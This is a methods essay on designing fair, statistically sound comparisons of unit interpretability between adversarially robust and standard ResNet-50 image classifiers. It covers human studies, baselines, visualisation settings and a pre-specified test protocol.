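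Salman and colleagues tested how well features learned on ImageNet worked for other tasks, and their results show why accuracy and robustness need separate controls. Robust networks often did better than standard ones despite being less accurate on ImageNet. But among six architectures trained with the same budget of 3, the more accurate networks did better on CIFAR-10. The best budget also varied, from 3 for CIFAR-10 to 1 for CIFAR-100 and roughly a tenth of these values for most other datasets, so the conclusion of a study with only one budget could have depended on which budget it used.

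### How many units, and how many networks?

In Zimmermann and colleagues' human study, the margin of error of about 4.5 points for the difference between two networks comes from this 95% interval, with 84 units per network and a standard deviation of 15 points between units:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{84}+\frac{0.15^2}{84}}\approx \pm 0.045$$

A study that makes five such comparisons should use 99% intervals, which widen the margin to about 6 points but keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%.

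Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 430 units per network. At 30 answers per unit, 40 answers per person and the study's payment of $2.79 per person, this would cost about $900 for each network and kind of reference image, not counting rejected answers. It would be cheaper to test more units with fewer answers each. The study collected 2,520 answers per network and kind of image. With an average score of 80%, spreading these over 252 units, or 10 per unit, would reduce the margin to about 3.1 points, although each unit's score would be less reliable.

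All these intervals describe two particular networks, but the claim is usually about adversarial training in general. Training again with a different random seed gives different weights and perhaps a different average score. Suppose the averages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With k runs of each kind and 84 units from each run, the interval becomes

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(0.02^2+\frac{0.15^2}{84}\right)}$$

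The margin is ±7.2 points with one run of each kind and ±3.2 with five, or somewhat more if the spread between runs has to be estimated from so few. Testing more units can't replace extra runs, because even perfectly accurate scores for every unit in two networks would leave a margin of ±5.5 points.

Trying many networks and reporting only the best can also mislead. Salman and colleagues avoided this by using one set of random seeds to choose the budget and another to measure its performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of interpretability research, recommends reporting both the findings that hold for every seed and those that hold for only some.

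### Inactive units, layers and thresholds

Some units hardly ever activate, and their number may differ between networks. Suppose two networks each have a layer of 512 units, and half of the active units in each layer are object detectors. If 5% of the standard network's units and 20% of the robust network's are inactive, the standard network has 243 object detectors and the robust one has 205, or 16% fewer, although its active units are just as likely to detect objects.

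The human study could have included inactive units unnoticed. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from convolution and normalisation layers, and in ResNet-50 many of these outputs include negative values that the network then replaces with zero. A unit whose output is always negative still gives a ranking of photographs, and people may be able to predict that ranking, even though the next layer receives only zeros from the unit.

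The choice of layers can even reverse a result. Suppose robust units score 10 points higher in early layers and 5 points lower in late ones. If early and late layers count equally, the robust network is 2.5 points ahead. But if 80% of the units are in late layers, an average over all units puts it 2 points behind. Even when researchers draw a layer first and then a unit, as in the human study, two random samples can contain different mixes of layers. If the two networks have the same architecture, researchers can easily take the same number of units from each layer of both.

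When labels are assigned automatically, a fixed threshold may suit one network's units better than the other's. Oikarinen and colleagues tested ways of scoring labels on units whose concepts were known. A result of 1 meant that a method scored every correct label above every wrong one. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They suggest that methods with a threshold did worse because they discard information and because no single threshold works well for all units. Where a method needed a threshold, they chose the threshold on 5% of the units and tested it on the rest.

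Correlation is also useful for comparing networks because it doesn't change if a unit's activations are all multiplied by ten or increased by a constant amount. Cosine similarity passed the same sanity checks but depends on a unit's average activation, so one network could score higher simply because its units have a different average.

### Why no choice of visualisation settings is neutral

Using identical settings for both networks favours whichever network the settings suit, often the one researchers used to develop them. Tuning the settings for each network removes this bias but introduces another, because someone has to decide what counts as a good image. In the human study, the first authors initially judged which settings were best.

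The study's fixed rule for setting each unit's diversity weight is much better than tuning by eye, but it may still not be neutral, because it depends on how much more strongly synthetic images can activate a unit than photographs can. This gap was smaller in the robust network that Geirhos and colleagues examined than in a standard one. If the same is true of the robust network in the human study, the rule would tend to give robust units a smaller diversity weight, and their synthetic images would then have fewer of the stray details that the diversity term can add.

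Some of the robust network's advantage with synthetic images could therefore come from the rule. This is a guess, because that network had an L2 budget, while the one Geirhos and colleagues examined had an L-infinity budget. Repeating the human test with images made without the diversity term would check it.

The best solution is to report results over a range of settings. In this invented example, people predict units' responses from synthetic images made with three strengths of regularisation:

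| Regularisation | Standard | Robust | Robust network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 72% | 17 points |
| Medium | 62% | 73% | 11 points |
| Strong | 67% | 70% | 3 points |

If both networks use the same settings, the robust network's lead could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. With the best setting for each network, the robust network would reach 73% and the standard network 67%, a lead of 6 points. The robust network leads throughout the full table, but the size of its lead depends mostly on the settings.

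Barez and colleagues measure this sensitivity as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. It is 0.20 for the standard network here and 0.04 for the robust one, so the main difference may be that the robust network depends less on regularisation. The measure depends on the range of settings tried, so researchers should choose the range before they see the results. If they also tune the settings for each network, they should tune on separate units and give both networks the same number of attempts.

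### Two networks, two methods

Testing both networks with two methods can show whether an advantage depends on the method. Here is an invented result for the forced-choice test:

| Reference images | Standard | Robust | Robust network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 81% | 1 point |
| Synthetic images | 60% | 72% | 12 points |

If robust units were easier to understand in general, people should do better on them with both synthetic images and photographs. Here the advantage of robust units almost disappears with photographs, so it depends on combining robust networks with synthetic images. A similar advantage with both kinds of image would be much stronger evidence that the units themselves are easier to understand, though the two methods could still share a bias.

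The human study had roughly this pattern, with a significant lead for the robust network only with synthetic images. But a significant result in one row and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the leads differ. With a margin of 4.5 points, a lead of 6 is significant and a lead of 3 is not, even though they are only 3 points apart. The right test compares the leads directly:

$$(R_{\text{synthetic}}-S_{\text{synthetic}})-(R_{\text{photo}}-S_{\text{photo}})$$

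where R and S are the robust and standard networks' average scores. In the example this is 11 points. If people judge the same 84 units per network with both kinds of image, its margin is about 6.4 points when a unit's two scores are unrelated and 4.5 when their correlation is 0.5. The 11 points would be significant either way.

The design can fail if one row is too easy. If people scored close to 100% on both networks with photographs, a real difference between the units couldn't show up. Adding test photographs from lower in each unit's range would help.

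### Baselines from networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every analysis on networks with random weights as well, and reporting whether the finding is stronger in the trained network. The paper lists several methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a similar failure in brain imaging, where researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

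The same untrained network can serve as the baseline for both a standard and a robust ResNet-50, so subtracting its score from each doesn't change the difference between them. It can change how we interpret that difference, though. Suppose 40% of units in the untrained network respond mainly to colour, compared with 10% in the standard network and 20% in the robust one. The robust network's extra colour detectors could then be left over from its untrained state rather than created by adversarial training.

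A random rotation can test whether a difference between the networks is specific to a layer's units. As in the experiment by Bau and colleagues, it replaces the units with random mixtures of them, which requires no new training. If the random mixtures are also simpler in the robust network, the difference belongs to the whole layer and not specifically to its units. Twenty rotations are enough for a basic test of whether the units differ from random mixtures. If the real units score higher than all 20 rotated versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

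### New images and interventions

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different images from those used to choose it. These images should also cover the unit's whole range of activation. But even if a label scores well on new photographs, another explanation can score equally well if the photographs come from the same kind of collection.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that activates for these people could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only examples that separate the two, such as a man who isn't a doctor, can show which. The same problem arises when a unit in a robust model responds to blue skies. Pictures of red skies and blue walls would show whether it detects sky or just blue.

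When researchers remove units to test whether the network needs them, Barez and colleagues recommend removing random groups of the same size for comparison. They also suggest measuring how specific the effect is by dividing the effect on the target task by the sum of the effects on all tasks tested. If removing a group of texture detectors lowers the score by 6 points on texture decisions, 2 on shape and 2 on colour, the effect's specificity is 0.6. An equal effect on all three would give 0.33.

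Comparing networks by removing units can still mislead. If a robust network has more copies of each feature than a standard one, removing one unit will do less damage even if the feature is just as important. Removing progressively larger groups of units would help reveal this. A more basic limitation, raised by Leavitt and Morcos, is that the network learned its weights with the unit present, so removing it can't show whether a network trained without such units would have done equally well.

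### Stating the hypothesis in advance

Leavitt and Morcos call a hypothesis falsifiable if some specific result would show it to be wrong, and they show how to strengthen one in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to refute. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be refuted, but finding such neurons would be weak evidence that selectivity matters. A better version predicts that removing selective neurons will reduce accuracy.

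The strongest version of the prediction specifies which images the network will do worse on when a neuron is removed, and that the damage will increase with the neuron's selectivity. It also covers the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If that hypothesis is right, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single curve neurons.

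Researchers can also influence a result through choices they make after seeing the data, such as which answers to exclude. In the human study by Zimmermann and colleagues, 43% of the answers failed at least one quality check, so different exclusion rules could change the outcome. Colin and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their quality checks in advance. The same precaution applies to the choice of units, thresholds and visualisation settings.

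*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not require this much planning for exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. For example, a researcher can browse synthetic images freely, notice that robust units look simpler, and then plan a test of that hypothesis on new units.

### A protocol for "robust units detect simpler features"

Testing this claim requires a definition of "simpler". Chen and colleagues used the word for smoother filters, lower-level labels and fewer kinds of input per unit, and a network can be simpler in one of these ways but not another. One workable definition is that a unit is simpler if basic properties of a photograph predict more of its activation. These properties could be the average colour and the strength of edges at several angles and sizes, measured in each square of a coarse grid.

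A specific hypothesis would then be that, compared with equally accurate standard checkpoints, adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 increases the share of variance these properties explain by at least 0.05, averaged over the units of ResNet-50. The test could run as follows:

1. Write down the hypothesis, the list of properties and all exclusion rules.
2. Train five standard and five robust networks with the same code, saving checkpoints of the standard ones. Pair each robust network with a checkpoint of the same accuracy.
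3. Draw 20 units from each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks in every network. Replace any unit that is active for fewer than 0.1% of photographs, and report how many there were.
4. Use half of the photographs to fit a linear prediction of each unit's activation. Measure the share of variance it explains in the other half.
5. Calculate the average difference between the robust network and the checkpoint for each of the five pairs.
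6. Repeat the measurement on the finished standard networks, an untrained network, randomly rotated layers, and networks with other budgets, including 0.01.
7. Test the same units with a second method, such as the share whose best label, by correlation, is a colour or texture.
8. Edit some of the remaining photographs. In one version, change the colours but keep the object. In another, replace the object with a different one of similar colour and texture. Simpler units should respond more to the first change than to the second.

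If the five differences have a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% interval around their average is about ±0.037. An average of 0.10 would support the hypothesis, because the whole interval would be above 0.05. An average of 0.06 would suggest a real difference but leave its size uncertain. An average of 0.01 would refute the hypothesis, because the whole interval would be below 0.05.

The other measurements test rival explanations:

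| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Robust units are simpler than those of the finished standard networks, but not those of the checkpoints | Lower accuracy or incomplete training could explain the difference |
| The network with a budget of 0.01 differs from the standard one just as much | Something else in the training procedure is probably responsible |
| Random mixtures of robust units are simpler by the same amount | The difference belongs to the layer and not to its single units |
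| The labels show no difference | The finding depends on the definition of "simpler" |
| Robust units respond more to a new object than to new colours | The properties predict activation only because they accompany certain objects |

The result may depend on which basic properties are listed, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with a second list. If the average difference is clearly below 0.05 with both lists, the hypothesis is wrong, no matter how simple the robust units look in synthetic images.
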